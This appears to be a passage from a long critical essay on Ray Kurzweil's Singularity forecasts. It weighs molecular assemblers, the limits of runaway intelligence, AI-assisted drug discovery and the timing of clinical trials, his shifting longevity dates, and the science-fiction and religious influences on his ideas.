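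Replies like these make a forecast very hard to refute. If someone claims that technology as a whole is accelerating, a major technology that stands still should count against the claim. It can't if defenders can reply that a future invention will make that technology irrelevant. The invention here is uploading, which Kurzweil doesn't expect until the 2040s. Uploading is also supposed to result from acceleration, so the reply assumes the acceleration that the slow technologies call into question.

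Still, people sometimes get around an obstacle by replacing the technology that faces it. The slow improvement of horses didn't matter in 1905, because cars would replace them. Within a few years of Quiggin's review, Amazon was selling electronic books that arrived in about a minute, although the ships were no faster. But both substitutes were already in use, since cars were running in 1905 and people were downloading books in 2005. A forecaster can measure how fast a working substitute is improving, even if it works badly. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, so there is no such record to extend.

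In *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*, the futurist Cannon (2011) openly defends answering practical obstacles with speculation. The physicist Michio Kaku had listed six obstacles, including slow progress in software and the huge cost of mapping the brain. Cannon called them at least as speculative as the Singularity, and wrote that "we can reasonably speculate our way around them". That is fair if the question is whether the Singularity could ever happen, but a forecast with a date must also allow for the time it takes to get around each obstacle. Cannon says that if people have badly underestimated the brain's complexity, the delay would be "decades – not centuries or millennia", which would still be enough to make the 2045 date wrong.

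Quiggin's review also suggests a way to judge whether fast progress in computing will speed up an economy whose other parts improve slowly. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which is roughly the percentage by which people use more of it when its price falls by 1%. Suppose computing becomes a thousand times cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.2, people use about 4,000 times as much and spend four times as much on it, so computing makes up a growing share of the economy and growth speeds up. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 250 times as much and spend a quarter of what they did. Computing then becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before.

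In 2005 Quiggin thought the figure was slightly above 1. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) describes a future in which AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely unaffected. He now finds this a bit more plausible than AI taking over the economy, "but no one can tell for sure".

### The dispute over molecular assemblers

A molecular assembler would make deliveries unnecessary by building objects one atom or molecule at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Kurzweil expects nanobots based on similar technology to repair bodies and link brains to computers. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued in 2001 that an assembler was physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003)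 introduces the letters in which the two men debated the question.

Smalley pointed out that a typical chemical reaction involves between five and fifteen atoms, all moving at once. He imagined a machine with a finger to control each atom. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machine would bring two reactive molecules together at a chosen position and angle, and the atoms in each would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. He wrote that enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

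Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would carry molecules on conveyors and keep them apart until they were in position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley wrote back that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way you want. He suspected that the list of reactions that work reliably would be "a very, very short list".

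Reliability matters because even rare errors add up over many steps. Kurzweil expects a nanobot to contain up to millions of atoms. If a machine takes a million steps to build one, and each step succeeds 99.999% of the time, only about one nanobot in 22,000 will be free of mistakes. If each step succeeds 99.9999% of the time, more than a third will be. Drexler expected spare parts to compensate for some failures, and claimed that well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

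In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) took Drexler's side. He called life the "ultimate existence proof" of an assembler, and wrote that if Smalley were right, nobody would be alive to discuss it. He also had a good answer to Smalley's point that a single nanobot would need millions of years to make anything useful. At a billion atoms a second, one machine would take 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, but a trillion machines would take ten minutes, and a machine that can copy itself would reach that number in forty doublings.

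The argument from living cells is weaker. Cells prove that molecular machines can build proteins in water, but Smalley had already accepted that. Kurzweil wants machines made of diamond-like material that are thousands of times faster and stronger than cells, and no living thing makes such machines. He admitted in the same essay that nobody had fully specified the design of an assembler.

Smalley also overstated his case when he claimed that water is essential. In 1984 the chemists Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown that an enzyme from a pig's pancreas works in a solvent containing almost no water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler says he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim.

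The physicist Richard Jones criticised Drexler on different grounds in "Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture" (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Jones accepted that tiny machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but argued that Drexler had shrunk the gears and bearings of ordinary engineering to a scale where they would work badly. At room temperature, moving molecules constantly hit parts this small, making them bend and shake. Surfaces stick together, and the surface of a very small piece of diamond may rearrange itself. Cells cope because their parts are soft and make use of the shaking and sticking. Jones concluded that rigid machines might work only in a cold vacuum, where they would have little practical value. Kurzweil had replied to similar worries that diamond-like parts would be stiff enough to resist the shaking. But he needs nanobots that work in the bloodstream, which is warm, wet and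 full of molecules that stick to things.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and a panel of the US National Research Council carried one out in 2006. The panel found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such machines would be, or what range of reactions they could perform, and it recommended experiments.

Chemists have since made progress, though mostly with the softer kind of machine. Ben Feringa, whose 58-atom motor Kurzweil had cited as evidence, shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecule that joins three amino acids in a set order, but it takes hours to form each bond, while a ribosome forms about twenty a second. Biochemists can now design new proteins on a computer, the route towards assemblers that Drexler first suggested in 1981. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler or a nanobot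 that copies itself. In 2003 Kurzweil expected "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s", and in his 2024 book he expects medical nanobots in the 2030s.

More intelligence would certainly help the search for possible reactions, and a far better chemist might find that Drexler's list is long after all. But intelligence can't add reactions to the list if it is short.

### Walsh's doubts about runaway intelligence

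Some critics doubt that intelligence itself will grow as Kurzweil expects. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would surpass people in 30 or 40 years, but thought a runaway increase in their intelligence was unlikely.

He adapted an argument from Vinge that a dog would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". This argument has weakened considerably since 2016. AI developers have made much of their progress by training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Since 2024 they have also improved models' results in mathematics by letting them reason for longer before answering, so extra time often helps a language model with a proof even though it would not help a dog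 play chess. However, developers first had to invent a kind of network that could use the extra computing power.

Another of Walsh's arguments, which he considered among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to make yourself better at it. In 2016, no deep-learning system had improved deep learning, and people had made every advance. This is no longer so clear, because AI now does a growing share of AI research, although it has not obviously sped up the field as a whole.

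He also doubted that human intelligence is a special threshold beyond which machines would suddenly begin improving much faster. His doubt has held up well so far. Today's AI is far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so there is no single moment when it passes the human level.

His argument about diminishing returns is harder to judge. Suppose an AI improves itself by 50%, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before. It could improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found returns that diminish even more steeply by one measure. Ten times as much computing reduced a model's error in predicting text by only about 11%. Yet models with slightly smaller errors could write programs and prove theorems, which earlier models could hardly do. Walsh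 had warned that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it, and the same is true of diminishing returns.

Walsh's remaining arguments concern hard limits, and they are as strong now as when he made them. Some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning no computer program can solve every case. Others are like breaking a code by trying every key, where even exponential progress in hardware helps little. Walsh concedes that clever methods often avoid the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through many points is one of these hard problems in general, but in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter.

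Quiggin gives weather forecasting as an example of a problem that needs exponentially more computing for steady improvement. Longer forecasts also need more precise measurements, because small errors in the initial measurements grow quickly. If errors double every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as precise. A superintelligent forecaster would still need someone to install the instruments that take these measurements.

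### Proofs and clinical trials

In a 2024 essay excerpted in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" His example is particle physics, where physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

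Mathematics is at the opposite extreme, because a mathematician needs no laboratory or volunteers and a computer can check a finished proof. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and no more than four in any one year. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who long doubted that the Singularity was near, as saying that it has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, but he still does household chores such as unloading the dishwasher.

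The drug rentosertib shows how different medicine is. Insilico Medicine used AI to find it as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to naming a candidate drug in 2021. In September 2026 it announced, in "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...", that it had begun the last stage of testing before approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. The whole process will then have taken about ten years, most of them spent on tests, so even finding the drug instantly would have saved only about 18 months.

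The vaccines against Covid-19 are the best evidence that testing can go much faster. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, 30,000 people had volunteered for the main trial, and the disease was spreading so fast that the results came quickly. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, describes a more recent case in which doctors treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene therapy designed from scratch for him alone. So far it seems to be working. So regulators can move quickly when the need is urgent. But even the Covid vaccine, designed in days, took most of a year to test, and ageing is far slower than an infection.

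### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. People would still die in accidents, but they would no longer get closer to dying of old age. The cures can arrive gradually. Steele imagines a child of the 1950s who survives thanks to the polio vaccine, later avoids a heart attack by taking statins, and then lives long enough to benefit from a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

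Kurzweil's date for this has moved several times. In Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology* (2006), he expected it by about 2021. ABC News' *Nanotech Could Make Humans Immortal by 2040, Futurist Says* (2009) reported his date as 2024. In Fight Aging!'s *The Playboy Interview with Ray Kurzweil* (2017), he put it around 2029. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, expected "the most diligent and informed people" to get there around 2030. By October 2025 he was saying "roughly 2032", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, gives the same date. The forecast has slipped eleven years in twenty, while his date for human-level AI has not changed since 1999. If it keeps slipping at that rate, the predicted date will arrive around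 2040.

Medicine has a long way to go. Steele says that people now gain a couple of months of life expectancy each year, but that average includes children whom medicine saves. Older people gain less. The remaining life expectancy of Americans aged 65 rose from about 14 years in 1950 to nearly 20 in 2019, or about one month a year. *Ray Kurzweil*, a page on LifeArchitect, quotes Kurzweil as saying that people who are diligent about their health can already regain as much as four months a year.

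The table applies Kurzweil's estimate that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, then shows how fast the gain would have to double to meet his predicted date.

| Gain in months per year | Reaches 12 months if it doubles every decade | Doubling time needed to reach 12 months by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Americans aged 65) | 2062 | 1.7 years |
| 2 (Steele's figure) | 2052 | 2.3 years |
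| 4 (Kurzweil's figure for the diligent) | 2042 | 3.8 years |

Even with his most favourable figure, Kurzweil's general rate of progress gives a date ten years later than his forecast. His forecast therefore requires medicine to speed up much more than technology as a whole, and he expects AI to make that happen. Steele quotes a similar prediction from Amodei, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If that meant ten times the present gain of two months, people would gain 20 months of life expectancy a year, more than Kurzweil's forecast requires.

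Others working on ageing give later dates or reject the idea. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reports that Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives, puts the chance at about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. The gerontologist Jay Olshansky thinks dramatic life extension is implausible this century. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that the rise in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in most of the countries where people live longest.

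Official death statistics would be a clear test of the forecast if it applied to everyone at once. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by about 8% a year to stop that risk rising with age. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 1% a year between 1950 and 2019. If everyone reached escape velocity in 2032, the rate would halve by 2040, and the change would be obvious. But Kurzweil says that the most diligent people will get there first, so a defender of the forecast could always explain a death in 2035 by saying that the person wasn't diligent enough.

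### Simulated trials

Kurzweil argues that computers will overcome the slowness of medicine by taking over the testing. By the end of the 2020s, he writes, biological simulators will produce some of the key data on safety and effectiveness "in hours rather than the years that clinical trials typically require". They could also test a drug on far more simulated patients, with many more combinations of illnesses, than any real trial can recruit. He accepts that people will have a legitimate concern that a simulation might miss something and pass a dangerous drug.

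Science Friday's *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, an extract from Kurzweil's book, makes a similar case for the search for new drugs. By one estimate there are 10⁶⁰ possible drug molecules, and Kurzweil contrasts an "exhaustive search" by AI with trials on a few hundred people. The search can't literally be exhaustive. Even at the 10³⁵ calculations per second that he associates with the Singularity, one calculation per molecule would take about 10²⁵ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. AI therefore has to predict which molecules are worth investigating. It is now very good at this, but its predictions still have to be tested.

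Simulation can replace some drug tests. In 2022 the United States dropped its legal requirement to test every new drug on animals, partly so that companies could use computer models instead. Human trials are much harder to replace, because about nine in ten of the drugs that enter them fail, despite having passed earlier tests. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to save lives. When researchers later tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats as intended, so a simulation of the heartbeat alone would have made them look beneficial.

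To avoid such mistakes, a simulator has to include whatever causes the unexpected harm, and researchers often learn the cause from trials. This is less of a problem for a familiar disease, because they have decades of records on it. For a drug that slows ageing, they have almost nothing to check the simulator against.

Insilico has already met this difficulty. Its researchers measured patients' "biological age" from proteins in their blood and found that rentosertib lowered it by as much as six years. But in *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes...* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026), the company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that proving the drug works against ageing would take a decade, if regulators approve it at all. He called the idea that AI is about to double human lifespans "absolute nonsense" and said that no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life. That last claim is too strong if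 it includes people who are already ill, because a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, which took more than five years, showed that a statin reduced deaths among people with heart disease by 30%.

A trial of a drug against ageing would probably take longer. Suppose the drug cuts the death rate by 10%, and researchers give it to half of a group of 70-year-olds, about 2% of whom would normally die in the first year. The researchers would need to record about 2,800 deaths to be reasonably sure of detecting the effect, which would take about six years with 20,000 volunteers. It would take less than a year with ten times as many, but they would learn only what the drug does in its first year. More money or better early signs of ageing could speed up the trial, and AI may well find such signs, but someone will still have to check that they predict how long people live. A trial that began today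 would produce results at about the time Kurzweil expects escape velocity to arrive.

### Obstacles that need agreement

Kurzweil also expects "political uncertainty and bureaucratic resistance" to simulated trials, but writes that "ultimately the effectiveness of the technology will win out". Adam Becker thinks this attitude is badly mistaken about the world's largest problems. Discussing a passage from his book in his interview with Hendrix, he argues that people already have the technology to deal with global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war. He sees them as problems of persuasion, justice and fairness, which more intelligence is unlikely to solve. Becker says that a superintelligence could solve global warming only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that".

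Becker separates politics from technology too sharply. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and governments that would never have accepted expensive electricity for the sake of the climate now build solar farms because solar power is cheap. A better invention can make agreement easier, or make less of it necessary. Becker admits that cleaner energy and machines that take carbon out of the air would help. Intelligence could also make someone better at persuasion, though people might reasonably object to a machine that could persuade them of anything.

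Kurzweil responds to concerns about inequality with the example of mobile phones. Thirty years ago only the rich could afford one, and it worked badly, but now there are billions of good ones. He expects treatments for ageing to follow the same path because the price of information technology falls exponentially. That may be true of designing a treatment, but getting it to everyone is a different problem. The polio vaccine, which saved Steele's imaginary child, has been available since 1955, and the oral version costs well under a dollar a dose. Polio still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan because fighting and mistrust have kept vaccinators away from many children.

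## What did science fiction and religion contribute to the vision?

Long before he drew his graphs, Kurzweil believed that people can overcome any obstacle with the right idea. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he traces this belief to the Tom Swift Jr. books, novels about a young inventor, which he discovered in 1956, when he was eight. He says the plot was always the same. Tom would get himself, and often the rest of the human race, into terrible danger, then retreat to his basement laboratory and think of an ingenious way out.

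Critics often describe the Singularity as science fiction or religion disguised as a forecast. Kurzweil names some of his influences. In other cases, a story or doctrine resembles his forecasts, but nobody has shown that he drew on it. Resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, since people who think about the same subject often reach similar ideas. Henry Adams, for example, expected accelerating progress to reach its limit in 1921, without having read any fiction about computers.

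### Clarke, Kubrick and Good

Kurzweil also drew on the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. The New Republic describes Clarke as Kurzweil's late friend and says that Kurzweil still quotes *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke's 1962 book of essays. Kurzweil opens his replies to critics with Clarke's rule, from that book, about scientists who call things impossible. The book also has a table of future inventions, which dates machines more intelligent than people to around 2080 and human immortality to around 2100. Kurzweil expects both superintelligence and longevity escape velocity in the 2030s.

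Clarke later added a more famous rule, that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". Kurzweil, who was a keen magician as a boy, quotes it in his prologue and applies it to the Harry Potter novels. He writes that within a few decades technology will produce essentially all of Harry's magic, either in virtual reality or in the real world with nanoscale devices. He considers only travel back in time more dubious.

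This is almost literally the magic wand objection, and it gets Clarke's rule backwards. Clarke meant that people couldn't tell a very advanced technology from magic. It doesn't follow that engineers can build any magic a novelist describes, because novelists can also describe impossible things. Kurzweil adds that Harry has to get every spell exactly right, just as a programmer has to get an algorithm right. That describes the work fairly, but unlike Harry, an engineer can't count on a solution existing.

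Kurzweil's forecasts also resemble Clarke's fiction. In *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores people's minds and gives them new bodies each time they return to life. In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), ancient aliens move first their brains and then their thoughts into machines, and eventually learn to store knowledge in the structure of space itself. Kurzweil's fifth and sixth epochs follow much the same course: people merge with machines, and then intelligence spreads through matter. The New Republic's reviewer likens the Singularity to the strange final act of the film version, not to HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew. Kurzweil must have known these stories, but he cites Clarke's essays instead to support his views.

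Researchers influenced the film in turn. Its director, Stanley Kubrick, took advice on computers from I. J. Good, who had proposed the intelligence explosion three years earlier, and from Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT who was Kurzweil's mentor. In Clarke's novel, Good and Minsky discover in the 1980s how to make neural networks grow by themselves.

Just after his 1965 remark about the last invention, Good noted that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." John W. Campbell, for example, had described machines that build better machines in his 1932 story "The Last Evolution." Researchers and novelists had been borrowing from each other for decades by the time Kurzweil quoted Good and Clarke in the same book.

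### Universes that wake up

Kurzweil calls his sixth epoch "the universe wakes up", which could also summarize *Star Maker* (1937), a novel by the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon. In the novel, civilizations join into shared minds that grow to include whole galaxies and finally the cosmos. They also surround their stars with structures that capture the light for energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson said he got the idea for such shells from the book, and Kurzweil discusses Dyson's shells in *The Singularity Is Near*. Vinge cites the novel in his 1993 essay.

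Stapledon's ideas therefore reached Kurzweil, at least through other people, but without his pessimism. Stapledon's cosmos wakes up when its stars are nearly exhausted, and the creator it has been searching for judges it coolly and goes on to make better ones.

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956) is an even closer match. People ask a series of ever more powerful computers how to reverse entropy, the gradual running down of the universe, and each computer replies that it doesn't have enough data. The later computers design their own successors, as in Good's hypothesis, although each takes a million years or more to do so. After every star has died and every human mind has merged with the last computer, it finds the answer and creates a new universe.

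One of Asimov's characters attempts a version of Kurzweil's cosmic calculation. He says the population doubles every ten years, so once it has filled one galaxy, it will fill a thousand in a hundred years and the known universe in ten thousand. The hundred-year figure is right, because ten doublings multiply the population by 1,024, but ten thousand years is far too long. If there are a trillion galaxies, filling them takes only forty doublings, or 400 years.

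Like Kurzweil's 300-year estimate, this requires faster-than-light travel, which a novelist can assume. The similarity doesn't prove that Kurzweil borrowed from the story, since he doesn't mention it in his prologue and anyone who understands doubling could do the calculation.

### The story Vinge couldn't write

Vernor Vinge came to the idea of a prediction horizon partly through writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent after scientists link its brain to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to have the same treatment. In an explanation reprinted in *Vinge law*, he says he once tried something similar, and Campbell, by then a magazine editor, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

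Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. He later thought of another option, making them senile. He wrote that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

Vinge worked around the problem in his best-known fiction of the 1980s. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* credits *True Names* (1981) with establishing his reputation. Its hackers meet in a virtual world and fight a mysterious opponent who is taking it over. To win, two of them seize so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become superhuman. Afterwards they give it up, and the hero becomes an ordinary man again, able to grasp only a little of what he had understood.

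In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skipped over the Singularity. His characters miss it because they are inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still, and they come out to find the Earth empty. Fifty million years later, the few hundred survivors still disagree about whether everyone else died or turned into something greater. The plot concerns a murder that a human detective can solve.

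Vinge told *Strange Horizons* that other hard science fiction writers, who try to respect known science, do the same. Readers can often see where the author has added something to keep the background intelligible. In the 1983 *Omni* piece quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between. Charles Stross chose another solution in *Singularity Sky* (2003). According to a review on Fourmilab, a superintelligence emerges on Earth, moves nine-tenths of the population to other planets, and then stays mostly offstage.

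In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that hard science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. Kurzweil knew the essay well, and a website of his writings reprints it as *What is the Singularity?*

Vinge's experience is good evidence for part of his claim. Writers can't give a character better thoughts than their own, so no one can write a convincing inner life for a superhuman mind. But a novelist needs dialogue and motives, which Kurzweil's broad forecasts can do without. The difficulty of writing about superhuman minds also doesn't show that they are coming. Vinge, like Kurzweil, based that prediction on the trend in computer hardware.

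### Novelists against the Singularity

Science fiction writers also spread the best-known joke about the Singularity, that it is "the rapture of the nerds". Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, in which Christ will suddenly lift believers to heaven and leave everyone else to face disaster. In *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". People who copied themselves into machines have taken over Jupiter, and the heroine, who regards them as mere programs, wants to destroy them. The joke fits a sudden intelligence explosion better than Kurzweil's gradual merger of humans and machines, which he expects to reach everyone as prices fall.

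Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of a family through a Singularity. Machines dismantle the inner planets to build computers around the Sun, and automated companies trade so efficiently that people can't compete with them. The surviving humans flee to the edge of the solar system. Kurzweil forecasts similar engineering, but he expects people to be part of the resulting intelligence, whereas in Stross's novel it displaces them. Stross's machines stay near their star because communication over interstellar distances is too slow for them.

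The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks* reports a talk in which Stross said Vinge's original idea "got contaminated with a bunch of other stuff" from Kurzweil and Moravec. He said it had become, for some people, a "secular religion" in which AI turns us into AIs and we all go to heaven. He was more worried that people would use AI to take away our ability to make our own choices.

He took the criticism further in his essay *We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus* (2023). The title refers to a joke about a company that proudly builds a terrible machine from a novel whose author meant it as a warning. Stross argued that technology billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they had grown up on. He pointed out that authors like him write to entertain people and earn a living, not to predict the future, and that they inherit many of their assumptions from earlier authors.

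Stross's warning is about what people choose to build. It gives no reason to think they will fail, since enough money can make parts of a story come true. Farrell (2025) makes a related point in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book. He compares believers in transformative AI with the alchemists who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to pay for their search for the Philosopher's Stone. But he allows that such visions may have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive. He cites as a precedent the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists worked and saved because they feared damnation, and so built up the capital for the modern economy.

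### Omega, ancestors and the Second Coming

In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), the French Jesuit priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin told a story of the universe much like Kurzweil's. In it, matter develops into life, and life into thought. He expected human minds to form a single thinking layer around the Earth, the "noosphere", and finally to converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Cabinet (2017) finds an "almost exact overlap" between his vision and Kurzweil's.

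Teilhard's and Kurzweil's accounts are strikingly similar in their later stages, where minds combine and the universe reaches a kind of completion. The overlap in the earlier stages means little, because matter, life and thought appeared in that order. The two men also disagree about what causes the later stages. Teilhard's Omega draws evolution towards itself, whereas in Kurzweil's account each stage provides better tools for making the next.

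Kurzweil may be linked to Teilhard through the physicist Frank Tipler, who named his own Omega Point theory after Teilhard's and discussed the speed of light with Kurzweil. Krüger (2021), in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, treats Tipler and Kurzweil as members of one movement, along with Minsky and Moravec. Kurzweil could easily have encountered Teilhard's ideas this way, but that doesn't show he got his own from them.

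Russian cosmism is more clearly connected to space travel than to Kurzweil. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that people have a duty to use science to bring all their ancestors back to life, and to settle other planets to make room for them. Stross said in his talk that this movement laid the foundations of the Soviet space programme. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic mathematics of space rockets, had studied in Fyodorov's library as a teenager.

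Kurzweil shares Fyodorov's hope of bringing back the dead, though no one has shown that he learned from Fyodorov. Kurzweil has kept the letters and papers of his father, who died in 1970, so that AI can one day use them to recreate him. He has already used his father's writings to make a chatbot.

Bess compares Kurzweil with Teilhard and the philosopher Hegel, who saw history as the return of a divine Spirit to itself. He writes that all three treat the universe like an acorn growing into an oak, developing towards an end that was there from the start. He objects that no one could confirm or refute such a story without standing outside history and seeing all of it.

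This applies to the purpose Kurzweil sees in the universe but not to his dates. Anyone will be able to check at the end of 2029 whether he has won his bet about computers.

Bess also thinks Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic. After Auschwitz, Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which nearly led to nuclear war, Bess finds it more reasonable to believe that humanity has no fixed destiny. The criticism is partly unfair, because *The Singularity Is Near* has a long chapter on dangers such as engineered viruses and self-copying nanobots. But Kurzweil still gives a single date for the Singularity, without estimating the chance that a war or an epidemic will prevent it.

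A family story in Kurzweil's prologue has the same emphasis. His parents and grandfather had fled the Holocaust. His grandfather later visited Europe and came back with two main memories, of how graciously the people who had forced him out in 1938 treated him and of holding manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci. Kurzweil writes that both influenced him but that he has often returned to the second. He describes the religion of his childhood as "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

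In the Truthdig interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker says that Silicon Valley's belief in technological salvation comes from both science fiction, mostly from the first half of the twentieth century, and Christian apocalyptic movements. He says some of those movements expected technology to bring about the Second Coming.

Kurzweil's promises are similar to religious ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes his future as one without poverty, disease or want, in which people "live as long as we want". Similar phrases are also easy to find, but they don't prove a religious influence when they are common idioms. Vinge wrote that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", and St Paul wrote that the dead would rise "in the twinkling of an eye", but English speakers have used both phrases for centuries to mean "suddenly".

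Of the two influences Becker names, only science fiction is well documented in Kurzweil's case. His parents sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children spent six months on each religion, attending its services and talking to its leaders. The theme was "many paths to the truth", which has little to do with the apocalypse. Kurzweil may have picked up apocalyptic ideas from American culture in general, but so may nearly everyone else who grew up in the United States, including his critics.

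### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil rejects the comparison with religion. In an e-mail quoted in *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), he called it "incorrect", because religions arose before science and depend on faith. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he conceded at least apparent similarities between the Singularity and the transformations that religions promise. But he said he had reached his views by studying trends to time his inventions, and had not been looking for a substitute faith. His career supports this, since he ran technology companies for years before he wrote about the Singularity.

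Singularity Utopia (2011), a supporter using a pen name, goes further in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* and calls the Singularity the opposite of religion. The writer contrasts faith in supernatural powers with confidence in human ability. Kevin Kelly is more sceptical and thinks the Singularity offers scientific, non-religious people "the same comforting idea that heaven offers" to believers.

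Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison with religion. In his 2005 book, he wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities people attribute to God, such as unlimited knowledge and creativity, without ever reaching them. The book also contains a dialogue in which he tells Bill Gates that "we need a new religion". Gates asks whether there is a God in it, and Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be."

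His better defence is that events can prove him wrong. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which it couldn't. Most promises of heaven can't be tested this clearly. But a date alone doesn't make a belief scientific. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by 1844, and when that didn't happen, some of his followers decided that the predicted event had taken place in heaven, where no one could see it. Forecasters differ from prophets if they change their methods when their predictions fail. Kurzweil has changed his date for defeating ageing several times, but he still relies on the law of accelerating returns.

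### Does it matter where an idea comes from?

The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues that it is a mistake to ask whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate, because a prophecy expresses the hopes and anxieties of its age. In this reading, the Singularity puts human beings in the place God used to occupy. That may explain the idea's appeal, but Kurzweil's predictions should still be judged for accuracy, because he gives dates for specific events and people plan around them.

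Many correct ideas have come from novels or religious hopes, so a resemblance to either is not a good reason to dismiss an idea. Tsiolkovsky's equation works for every rocket, regardless of what Fyodorov thought rockets were for. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs, and the next year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release the energy.

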